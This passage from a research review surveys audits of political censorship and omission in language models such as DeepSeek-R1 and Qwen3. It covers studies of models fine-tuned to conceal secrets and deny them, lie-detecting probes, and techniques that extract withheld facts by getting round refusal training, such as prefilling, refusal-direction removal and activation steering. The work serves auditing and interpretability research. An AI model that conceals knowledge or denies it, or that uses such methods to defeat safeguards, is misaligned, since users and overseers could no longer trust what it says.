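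More training may not fix this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen's modified training method slowed that increase.

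The reward may be part of the problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation, not that the description is true. An experiment by Chalnev, reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), illustrates the difference. Descriptions from a similar tool identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

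## Finding the topics that DeepSeek-R1 avoids

An auditor who doesn't know what an answer leaves out can't give a probe candidates to rank, but can compare the answer with a second one. Contrastive prompting produces the second answer by asking the same question with one condition changed, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

An auditor checking answers about the dam could vary the language, the model or the framing of the question, or compare a model's reasoning with its final answer. Any difference may reveal an omission, but it can also have an innocent cause.

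| What differs | Sign of an omission | Innocent cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | The English answer names the village and the Chinese one doesn't | The translation changed the question slightly, or the model writes less in Chinese on any subject |
| Model | One model names the village and another doesn't | The second model gives shorter answers to everything |
| Framing | The model helps with a petition against a dam abroad but not against one at home | Petitioners face different laws or dangers in the two places |
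| Where one looks | The reasoning mentions the village and the answer doesn't | The model dropped a detail that was doubtful or beside the point |

A difference between two answers can also be due to chance. If a model mentions the village in one answer out of twenty, finding it in one answer and not in the next means little. An auditor therefore needs to ask each question repeatedly, and to use control questions, like Waight and colleagues' questions about other countries, to measure how much the two conditions differ on ordinary subjects.

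DeepSeek-R1 is unusually well suited to this kind of audit because its weights can be downloaded and it shows its reasoning before its answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025. Users soon reported that it refused questions about Chinese politics, and three audits followed that year.

### Reasoning compared with answers

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet, for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's own service, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They also asked about 20 control topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the assassination of Shinzo Abe.

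The audit distinguishes two types of censorship. In a hard refusal, R1 returns neither reasoning nor an answer. This happened with 12 topics (1.9%), four of which produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight an empty reply. In "semantic divergence", the reasoning is on topic but the answer contains none of the keywords from the prompt. The researchers calculated

relevance = 100 × (keywords in the answer / keywords in the reasoning)

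and counted a score of 0 as censorship. That applied to 72 topics, or 11.1%. It was more common for specific events than for general issues, and the most affected subjects were the legal system, politics and history. None of the control topics showed either type.

The measure is better at finding avoided topics than missing facts, because an answer could score 100 by repeating a protest's name while leaving out every death. An answer that described the protest in full would still score 0 if it called it "the incident" throughout.

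The control group is also too small. If 11.1% of ordinary topics also scored 0, a sample of 20 would still include none of them about 10% of the time. The 37 Chinese topics about technology, the environment and rural life make a better control, and none of them showed censorship either.

Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and treated the text it wrote as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "policy" and "evidence" often appeared in V3's text but not in R1's answer. The researchers conclude that R1 suppresses references to transparency and accountability.

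This evidence is weaker than the keyword counts. The words most often missing from R1's answers also included "review", "dimension" and "objective", as well as "suggestion" and "improve" for specific events. The prompt contained only the reasoning, and V3 might well use such words if it took that reasoning as a text to assess. A difference in the task may therefore partly explain the missing words.

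### Prompts chosen because R1 censors them

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test. They compiled 96 sensitive subjects from the same archive and collected English questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe and, of the rest, kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

R1 explicitly refused 2.7% of these prompts and responded to the other 97.3% with a stock reply that was positive about China and didn't answer the question. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification will surely come. The reasoning was blank in all 10,030 cases, so comparing it with the answers would have found nothing.

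Naseh and colleagues gave the same prompts to V3, which produced a stock reply to 1,296 of them (12.92%) and refused 48 (0.48%). The total was 13.4%, compared with 100% for R1.

The choice of prompts exaggerates this difference. Suppose two models each censor half of all questions, and which half depends on chance details of wording. If an auditor keeps only the questions that the first model censored, that model scores 100% and the second scores 50%, although they censor equally often. Choosing questions by the second model's behaviour would reverse the result. The set of 10,030 questions also excludes every question that V3 censors but R1 answers.

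The comparison of languages has the same flaw, because the English figure is 100% only as a result of how the researchers chose the prompts. When they translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. These three figures can be compared with one another, but not with the English figure.

A fresh set of questions gives a fairer estimate of R1's censorship rate. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 questions on each of the 96 subjects, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 subjects and more than 90% on 86. The lowest reported rate was 66.67%, for the Great Leap Forward, so the average was probably at least 94%. R1 therefore does censor direct questions heavily. The researchers didn't give these questions to V3, so how much the two models differ remains uncertain.

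The way a request is framed also affects whether R1 censors its answer. R1 showed no sign of censorship when it summarised or translated the archive's 1,965 deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. This doesn't prove that R1 learned those facts in training, because the prompt contained the text.

Framing may also help explain why the two audits found such different rates, since one asked R1 to comment on a topic and the other asked direct questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that *R1dacted* tested distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's output. But *R1dacted* drew its main results from the full R1, and the six distilled models it also tested censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts. Language doesn't explain the difference well either, since the rate in Chinese was 99.57%.

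### A search that needs no list

Both audits began with a list of topics already known to be censored in China. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) developed a method that works without one. It resembles a web crawler, a program that finds new pages by following links from pages it has already found.

The search starts from the generic phrase "a sensitive topic" and gets the model to name related subjects it might avoid. A program removes duplicates and tests each new subject by having the model write six requests about it and respond to them. If the model fails to write or carry out at least half of the requests, the subject counts as refused and becomes a starting point for further searching. At the end, another model groups similar subjects.

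The researchers tested how much such a search misses by running it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers published the 36 topics that its safety training covers. According to the paper's summary, the search found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, although the breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts. Most of the topics that both methods missed were personal remarks by the user, such as sharing a dream.

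Simply asking was much less successful with DeepSeek-R1-70B, a distilled version of R1. It didn't reveal the subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, whereas the search found refusals on Taiwan, human rights, protests, censorship and several other such subjects. The search also found refusals in a compressed copy of R1 1776, a version of the model that another company fine-tuned to remove the censorship.

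These results seem to conflict with *R1dacted*, which reported that the same distilled model censored only 0.15% of prompts. But the search is designed to move toward subjects that trigger refusals, so it is better for identifying those subjects than for estimating how often an ordinary user would encounter a refusal.

Rager and colleagues also checked whether blank reasoning could serve as a warning sign. In a balanced set of 300 responses, the reasoning stopped immediately in 96% of the refusals. But 40% of the responses with blank reasoning were not refusals. Some were short, harmless answers, and others were longer answers that followed the Party's position. A search that counts only refusals misses those longer answers, even when they leave out most of what the user asked about.

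### Short answers, official wording and deflection

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) studied more than refusals. They asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the other models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

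The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even with refusals excluded. Length is only a rough sign of omission, because some models are brief on every subject, and most of the models dated from 2023. The researchers also counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at 8.32%, were within that range.

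Some of these inaccurate answers were fluent but left out relevant facts. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, but didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Other answers disputed the question or made something up. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A model might give that answer because it had learned to avoid discussing him, or because it had no information about him.

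By August 2026 there was evidence that newer models refuse less without becoming more candid. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, mostly on photographs of politically sensitive subjects. A judge model marked refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning answers that advance the government's official account. One such answer described a column of tanks on a Beijing avenue as a "military parade". The table shows the percentage of each kind of response for four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

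| Model | Released | Refusal | State-aligned framing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | August 2024 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | January 2025 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | September 2025 | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | November 2025 | 4.6 | 33.0 |

The rise in framing is large, but four models are too few to establish a firm trend. Even a perfect ranking of four models gives a p-value of 0.083, so this test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The newer models are also somewhat larger, and their typical answers are about four times as long as the oldest's, which leaves more room for an official phrase. A model that recognises more of the people and places in photographs also has more chances to repeat the official account of them.

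The framing rates are probably too low. Three people also labelled 200 of the responses, and the judge model caught only 44% of those that at least two of them marked as state-aligned. The labellers often disagreed about which responses were state-aligned, although they agreed almost completely on refusals. Searching for typical refusal phrases would miss even more, because it caught only 4.6% of the reframed answers.

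Missing facts were a poor sign of censorship in this test. About 85% of all responses lacked an expected fact or contained a false one, and the two non-Chinese models failed this check slightly more often than the Chinese ones. Most prompts asked only for a description of the picture, so a model could reasonably leave out the history behind it. Reframed answers more often replaced facts. Of those that failed the check, 57.0% invented or relabelled something, compared with 12.9% of the other failures.

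*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) compared refusals with what political scientists know about Chinese censorship. Earlier research on social media had found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could help people act together. The researchers therefore wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful politics. They varied whether the user wanted to organise others or only express an opinion, whether the user supported the government, and whether the setting was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

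Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in Canada but pointed the user to official channels for Chinese cities. The models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express opinions (59.7% and 32.6%), even when the aim was to support the government.

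American models also refused more often when the setting was China, rejecting 22.9% of those requests and 0.0% of requests set in foreign democracies. Caution about the user's safety could explain part of this pattern, since organising a protest is more dangerous in Beijing than in Toronto. Such caution doesn't easily explain why the Chinese models refused 23.6% of requests that only expressed support for a government. The test measures help with political activity, so it shows which subjects a model avoids but not which facts it leaves out.

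When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models often deflected without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Deflections made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. The difference in refusal rate between requests set in China and requests set abroad was 62 percentage points in English but only about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as refusals widened the difference in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English.

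### Corpus, post-training or filter

The wording of a refusal suggests that it comes from post-training or a separate filter, because ordinary web pages seldom contain an assistant's apology for not answering. Stock replies are harder to trace because a model could learn official phrases from training corpora, where Waight and colleagues found them to be common, or a developer could teach them directly.

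Comparing models that share their pretraining gives the best evidence that refusals come from later training. DeepSeek-R1-70B is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with further training on R1's output. In Rager and colleagues' search, this distilled model refused subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and the original Llama did not, so the further training must have introduced those refusals. DeepSeek may not have intended this, since a few of R1's refusals could have slipped into the roughly 800,000 training examples. R1 and V3 also share a pretrained base, so the difference between them, whatever its size, also arose after pretraining.

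Comparisons between Chinese and foreign models are less conclusive, because those models differ in both their corpora and their post-training. Pan and Xu found that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if Chinese text were a cause, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. They also found that the gap between Chinese and foreign models was smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, such as historical events that the government lets people discuss.

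The second observation counts against general caution or weak technology as the main cause. It doesn't rule out a censored corpus, because censors delete pages about the same topics that a developer would train a model to avoid. Pan and Xu say their study cannot establish that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation could also affect both the corpus and what developers train models to avoid. China's 2023 rules cover the lawfulness of training data as well as the screening and retraining of models. The regulator says that in a later campaign, BaiChuan's developer stopped using questionable data sources while other companies improved their blocking.

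Yang and colleagues found a larger effect of language, with state-aligned framing in 16.0% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of those to English ones. They point out that this can't show whether pretraining or post-training is the cause, since both can differ by language. The two non-Chinese models showed the effect too, at 6.4% and 1.6%. Their developers had no obvious reason to train them to favour the Chinese government, so their corpora are the likelier source.

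The researchers think a change in post-training explains the shift across Qwen generations better than a stable corpus would. That is reasonable, but developers usually change the corpus between generations too.

Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for those refusals, because a model that can explain how to organise a petition in an invented town has the skills to do so for a Chinese one. In a separate test, three of the four Chinese models recognised 95.2% of the critical opinions as not involving organisation, yet the four models had refused 42% of such requests in English. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their design can't show at which stage of training the behaviour arose. A model could have learned from its corpus to associate Chinese protests with official language, or developers could have trained it to avoid discussing them.

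A filter outside the model is a third possible cause. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that adding a risk control system raised the share of rejected queries to around 25% in the company's safety tests. Those tests covered harmful requests in general rather than Chinese politics. But Naseh and colleagues found that web chatbots censored many questions that the same models answered when run from downloaded weights. Auditing a chatbot therefore measures the filter and the model together, while auditing the weights can miss omissions that the chatbot's users encounter.

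## Recovering withheld facts from Qwen3

Finding that a model avoids a subject doesn't show which facts about it the model could state. A model that never mentions Charter 08, the manifesto that led to the arrest of the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, may be withholding it or may never have learned of it. But if the model names the manifesto in two out of ten answers without being given any documents, it has almost certainly learned the name.

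In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) built a test around this kind of inconsistency, using two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When asked about subjects such as the 1989 protests or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, both models often gave the official account but sometimes gave a correct one.

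A model that gets a fact right only some of the time may be withholding it or may have barely learned it. If weak recall were the main problem, reasoning before the answer should help, as it did with the Wikipedia facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. But with reasoning, the share of relevant facts in an average answer from Qwen3-32B rose only from 45% to 48%, and the share for the 8B model stayed at about 14%.

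In earlier experiments, researchers planted the secret themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to use information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed coded instructions, and the third tailored its advice to the user's gender. The researchers therefore knew what each model was concealing. But as they acknowledge, models given a single round of fine-tuning may conceal things differently from models that have gone through a developer's full training process. In an earlier draft of the study, the training data for two of the models lacked unrelated chat, and the secret left such strong traces in the activations that methods for reading them worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated chat.

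Qwen3 is a more realistic test because its behaviour wasn't planted for an experiment. But nobody outside Alibaba can look up what Qwen3 learned, so the researchers had to find another way to decide what a full answer should contain.

### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions, 80 on each of 12 topics, including Tibet, Taiwan, Xi Jinping and the early spread of COVID. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 gave 100 points for a correct answer, 50 for a refusal and 0 for a false answer. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using 10 to tune their techniques and reserving the other 90 for the test.

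They wanted questions that produce a mixture of true and false answers rather than constant refusals. Their rule excludes constant refusals, but it favours frequent false statements over an even mixture. A question that Qwen3 answers correctly half the time and falsely half the time averages 50, the same as one it always refuses. They also told GPT-4.1 not to count omissions as errors, so the test probably contains few questions to which Qwen3's usual answer is accurate but incomplete.

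The reference facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, which answered each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 extracted the politically sensitive claims from these answers. A claim became a reference fact if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and passed a check by Gemini 3 Flash. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For the question of why police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008, these include his part in drafting Charter 08 and the manifesto's criticism of one-party rule.

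Each Qwen3 model then answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash marked each fact as mentioned, absent or contradicted, and gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

The study reports completeness in two ways. The first is the average share of facts in a single answer, which is what an ordinary user gets. The second pools all ten answers and counts a fact as mentioned if more answers state it than contradict it, so one mention is enough if no answer contradicts it. Pooling shows how much a persistent questioner could extract, although someone without the list of facts would still have to work out which conflicting answers to believe.

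Without any special technique, Qwen3-32B gave 45% of the facts in one answer and 69% across ten. Qwen3-8B gave 14% and 26%. GPT-4.1 mini, which supplied the list of facts, gave 82% and 98%, so even an uncensored model leaves out almost a fifth of its own facts in a typical answer.

### Eight ways to get a fuller answer

The researchers compared eight main techniques, none of which supplies information about the sensitive topics. The table gives the percentage of reference facts mentioned in one answer, mentioned in ten, and contradicted in ten.

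| Technique | 32B: one answer | 32B: ten | 32B: contradicted | 8B: one answer | 8B: ten | 8B: contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.9 | 68.8 | 22.2 | 14.1 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Instruction to be truthful | 57.2 | 76.1 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Truthful examples in context | 72.3 | 85.9 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Opening of the answer supplied | 52.3 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
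| Model continues the user's message | 46.6 | 53.6 | 21.0 | 8.6 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Plain text without chat format | 53.5 | 85.1 | 7.5 | 29.2 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Steering of activations | 61.8 | 84.9 | 9.9 | 23.0 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Refusal direction removed | 61.2 | 85.7 | 9.0 | 24.5 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 55.4 | 77.3 | 16.6 | 52.3 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 82.0 | 97.8 | 0.8 | 82.0 | 97.8 | 0.8 |

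Telling a model to be truthful is the easiest technique. It helped Qwen3-32B, but the 8B model gave barely any more facts and refused in 35% of answers, up from 18%.

Adding examples to the context worked much better. Before the sensitive question, the researchers inserted 16 exchanges in which the same model had correctly answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This gave Qwen3-32B its fullest single answers. Random chat exchanges also raised honesty noticeably, so much of the benefit may come from the length of the conversation rather than from the truthful examples. The researchers suggest that censorship training may have less effect in conversations with several exchanges. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and was smaller with 32.

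Three techniques change the format in which the model writes. In the first, the researchers write the opening words of the answer, usually the question rephrased as a statement, and the model continues. This avoids many refusals, and both models gave more facts.

The second technique has the model continue the user's message instead of writing the assistant's reply, because training to conceal something may affect only the assistant's side of the conversation. It had worked in more than 90% of attempts on two of the three kinds of model in the artificial-secret experiment, but on Qwen3-32B, a commercially trained model, it lowered the honesty score from 42.8 to 37.9. The 32B model usually finished the user's message and then wrote a censored reply to it, while the 8B model tended to stop after a few words.

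The third technique drops the chat format, so that the model continues a document, as it did in pretraining. Over ten answers, Qwen3-32B gave 85% of the facts this way and 86% with examples in context. In a single answer, it gave only 54%, compared with 72% with examples. The plain-text answers evidently vary more, so the technique is more useful to an auditor who can sample repeatedly than to a user who asks once. The result doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the document also included a statement that an unbiased answer would follow a censored one.

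Steering changes a model's activations rather than its prompt. The researchers separately averaged a model's activations when it was told to be accurate and when it was told to be inaccurate, then added the difference to its activations as it wrote. Another technique uses copies of the models that other developers had modified by removing a direction in the activations associated with refusal. The two techniques performed about equally well, but the researchers expect that removing the refusal direction would easily have come first if they had chosen questions that Qwen3 always refuses.

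Removing a model's refusals also doesn't stop it from using official language. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) examined 27 answers about 1989 from a Qwen model. The model refused 23 times, and none of the 27 answers said that the army had fired on civilians. With the refusal direction removed, the model never refused, but some of its Chinese answers still used the official term for the events, roughly "political turmoil".

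Adding random noise to the activations had so little effect that the researchers left it out of the main comparison. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features that people can try to interpret, also achieved little. For a question about Falun Gong protests abroad, one active feature concerned handing out leaflets, which practitioners often do. But most features only reflected words already in the text. In the artificial-secret experiment, however, sparse autoencoders had generally helped a second model guess the secret.

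The best prompting techniques also worked on larger models. Casademunt and colleagues tried two of them on three leading open-weight Chinese models. The table gives the percentage of facts mentioned across ten answers.

| Model | No technique | Plain text | Examples in context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 67.2 |

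DeepSeek-R1's failures were mostly omissions. Ten ordinary answers together omitted 49% of the facts and contradicted 25%. With examples in context, only 4% were omitted. R1's reasoning often mentioned that the user had already asked a wide range of factual questions, and then concluded that it should answer.

According to an online summary also titled *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, the Chinese models GLM, MiMo and Kimi scored high on honesty without any elicitation technique, which left little to recover. Kimi did show some signs of censorship.

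### Training on honesty in general

Fine-tuning produced the largest change in the 8B model. The training examples had nothing to do with China. In many of them, the model receives instructions to mislead users, for instance by playing down a car's brake problems. A user then asks whether the model has deceptive goals or whether its last answer was honest, and the model learns to reply truthfully. The researchers trained the models only on that final reply, not on the deceptive answers before it.

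Casademunt and colleagues tried several datasets, with up to 5,000 examples from each. Replies written by Qwen models generally worked better than replies written by Claude. The best dataset for both models came from *Split Personality Training* (2026), a project that trains a separate honest persona to review a model's answers. That persona is switched off while the model writes its answers, but Casademunt and colleagues used the project's examples, which Qwen3-32B had written, to change the answers themselves.

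Over ten answers, the share of facts that the 8B model mentioned rose from 26% to 73%. The share that never came up fell from 30% to 7%, and the share it contradicted more often than it stated fell from 44% to 20%. A single answer contained 52% of the facts, up from 14%. Refusals fell from 18% of answers to 1%. Because the training data contained none of these facts, the model must have learned nearly all of them earlier, apart from any it guessed.

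Qwen3-32B improved much less, from 69% to 77% over ten answers. The researchers suggest that the 8B model initially scored lower because it was either more heavily censored or less capable. After fine-tuning, the 8B model came within four percentage points of the 32B model, and this small gap favours heavier censorship as the explanation.

Ordinary chat data also helped. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests with answers from an American model, and honesty scores rose, though less than with the best honesty data. The improvement disappeared when they kept the requests but replaced the answers with ones written by DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper's main text says this version lowered honesty scores, while its appendix says the results were close to those of the models before fine-tuning.

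Both versions in this comparison used the same requests, so something in the original answers made the difference. This counts against the idea that any further training erases censorship. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original answers may have passed on non-Chinese values, but the two sets of answers probably also differ in length and style. All the comparisons between datasets rest on the ten tuning questions, so small differences mean little. The rise from 26% to 73% is much better supported because it comes from the 90 test questions.

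### Qwen3 as a judge of its own answers

Elicitation is meant to get a better answer, while detection is meant only to tell whether an existing answer is false. To test detection, the researchers showed each Qwen3 model its own earlier answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. They compared this method with others by balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing and averages the share of untruthful answers a method flags and the share of truthful answers it passes.

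| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| Same model, answer presented as another's | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| The same after honesty fine-tuning | 79.8 | 85.8 |
| Same model, asked about its own last answer | 75.3 | 34.4 |
| The same after honesty fine-tuning | 61.1 | 63.1 |
| Probe | 71.3 | 82.7 |

Qwen3-32B came close to the uncensored judge. It flagged 81% of its own untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8% of its truthful ones. The 8B model was 13 points below GPT-4.1 mini and wrongly flagged 29% of its truthful answers, though this last figure is uncertain because the model gave so few truthful answers.

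Results were worse when the question came as a follow-up in the same conversation. The 8B model said it had been inaccurate or biased after 52% of its truthful answers and only 21% of its untruthful ones. Part of the problem may be how answers were labeled. An answer could count as untruthful because it gave few of the reference facts, even if it contradicted none of them, but the follow-up asked only about inaccuracy and bias. A model that had left out nearly everything but said nothing false could correctly reply that it had made no inaccurate statements.

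Good self-judgment also doesn't prove that a model has learned the missing facts. It might mark an answer as biased because the style resembles an official statement, without being able to say what happened.

The probes, small classifiers that read the models' activations, took less compute because the model didn't have to write a judgment. The researchers trained them on 306 contrastive pairs. Each pair contained the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The 8B model's probe did about as well as the model's own judgment, while Qwen3-32B's did 15 points worse.

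The probes have two weaknesses. The researchers set the cutoff so that only 1% of ordinary chat answers would count as deceptive, yet Qwen3-32B's probe flagged 43% of truthful answers on the censored topics. It may have reacted partly to the sensitive subject. Training on such pairs can also teach a probe to recognise that a model has been told to deceive. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many lie-detecting probes fail when a prompt asks for dishonesty and the user therefore expects a false statement.

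Training probes on more varied data seems to help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 150,000 examples and tested them on six Chinese models with the same 90 questions. On all but the smallest model, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.98, meaning that a false answer almost always scored as more deceptive than a truthful one. The test was easier than ordinary use, however, because it included only answers that a judge model had rated as almost entirely truthful or almost certainly false. This excluded partly true answers, which are common when a model leaves things out. Larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer political falsehoods than smaller ones.

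### How much Qwen3 really withheld

Good evidence supports the central finding that these models can produce many facts they usually omit or deny. The exact percentages are less certain, partly because the reference list consists of facts that recur in GPT-4.1 mini's answers. True facts that seldom appear in those answers can't count towards completeness, and GPT-4.1 mini's own score of 98% over ten answers is partly circular. In addition, only another language model checked the facts.

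Some of the facts are easy to guess. For a question about why a 2019 incident in the Hong Kong metro led to rumours and distrust, one listed fact is that videos of it circulated widely on social media. Other questions ask which restrictions human rights groups have reported, which implies that there were some. A model that writes longer and more varied answers will state more such facts by chance, and pooling ten answers counts each one that no other answer contradicts. Guessing is a poor explanation for correct names and dates, but the study doesn't report those separately.

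The count of contradictions also misses false details that a technique can produce alongside true facts. In one answer, the steered Qwen3-32B gave Liu Xiaobo's wife the wrong name and wrote that she had assured the authorities he would renounce his Nobel Prize. The grader recorded nine facts mentioned and none contradicted, although it gave the answer an honesty score of only 20.

Matched questions on ordinary subjects would show whether the techniques undo censorship or just produce fuller answers about everything. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) could serve as a model for this control, since it pairs sensitive prompts with prompts of the same form about events elsewhere, such as Tiananmen with the shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. If examples in context added as many facts about Kent State as about Tiananmen, much of the gain would not come from recovering withheld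 facts.

No technique removed all the false statements. Without any technique, 37% of Qwen3-32B's answers contradicted at least one reference fact. Plain text reduced this the most, to 17%, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1 mini. Honesty fine-tuning reduced the 8B model's rate from 45% to 37%.

Some of these errors may come from what the models learned rather than from withholding. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compared the probabilities Qwen3 models gave to true and false statements. An 8-billion-parameter model rated the true statement that the government sent troops against the protesters in 1989 more probable than three false alternatives. But it rated a false alternative more probable than the true statement that China censors discussion of the killings. A low probability can't show whether the model never learned that fact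 or learned to avoid stating it.

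## Whether fine-tuning corrects or entrenches omissions

Honesty fine-tuning helped Qwen3 state more facts about censored subjects only because the model had already learned them. If a model has never learned a fact, such as the name of a flooded village, a developer has to supply it, and doing so by fine-tuning can make the model less accurate on facts it learned earlier.

### Facts a model never learned

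Researchers had long suspected that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to make things up, because the training rewards answers the model has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on the base model PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

The researchers first checked which facts the model already had. For each question, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, they used ten prompts with different worked examples and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

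| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | Always right | Any result | 24 |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any result | 23 |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17 |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36 |

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They fine-tuned the model for up to 50 passes through each set and tested it on questions outside the set, which it had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

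The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm. The harm came later, as the model memorised them. Across all the runs, accuracy in percent roughly followed

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

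where K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half of the set is unknown, a model that learns only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that learns everything about 36.4%.

In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training set. They took this as a sign that the model was learning a general tendency to give answers with no basis in its existing knowledge.

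Their study covered only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in three others, from the Qwen and Llama families. The researchers trained the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. It learned 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on other highly known facts fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they trained it on the known facts alone, accuracy on those other facts stayed at about 96%.

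Their explanation differs and rests on an experiment in which a model learned which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the new names looked real, and by no more than 4 points when they were random identifiers. A habit of baseless answering should have formed in both cases, so it alone cannot explain the difference.

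Kaplan and colleagues therefore blame interference between similar names. In their simplified mathematical account,

change in the score of an old answer = push from the new fact × overlap between the two names,

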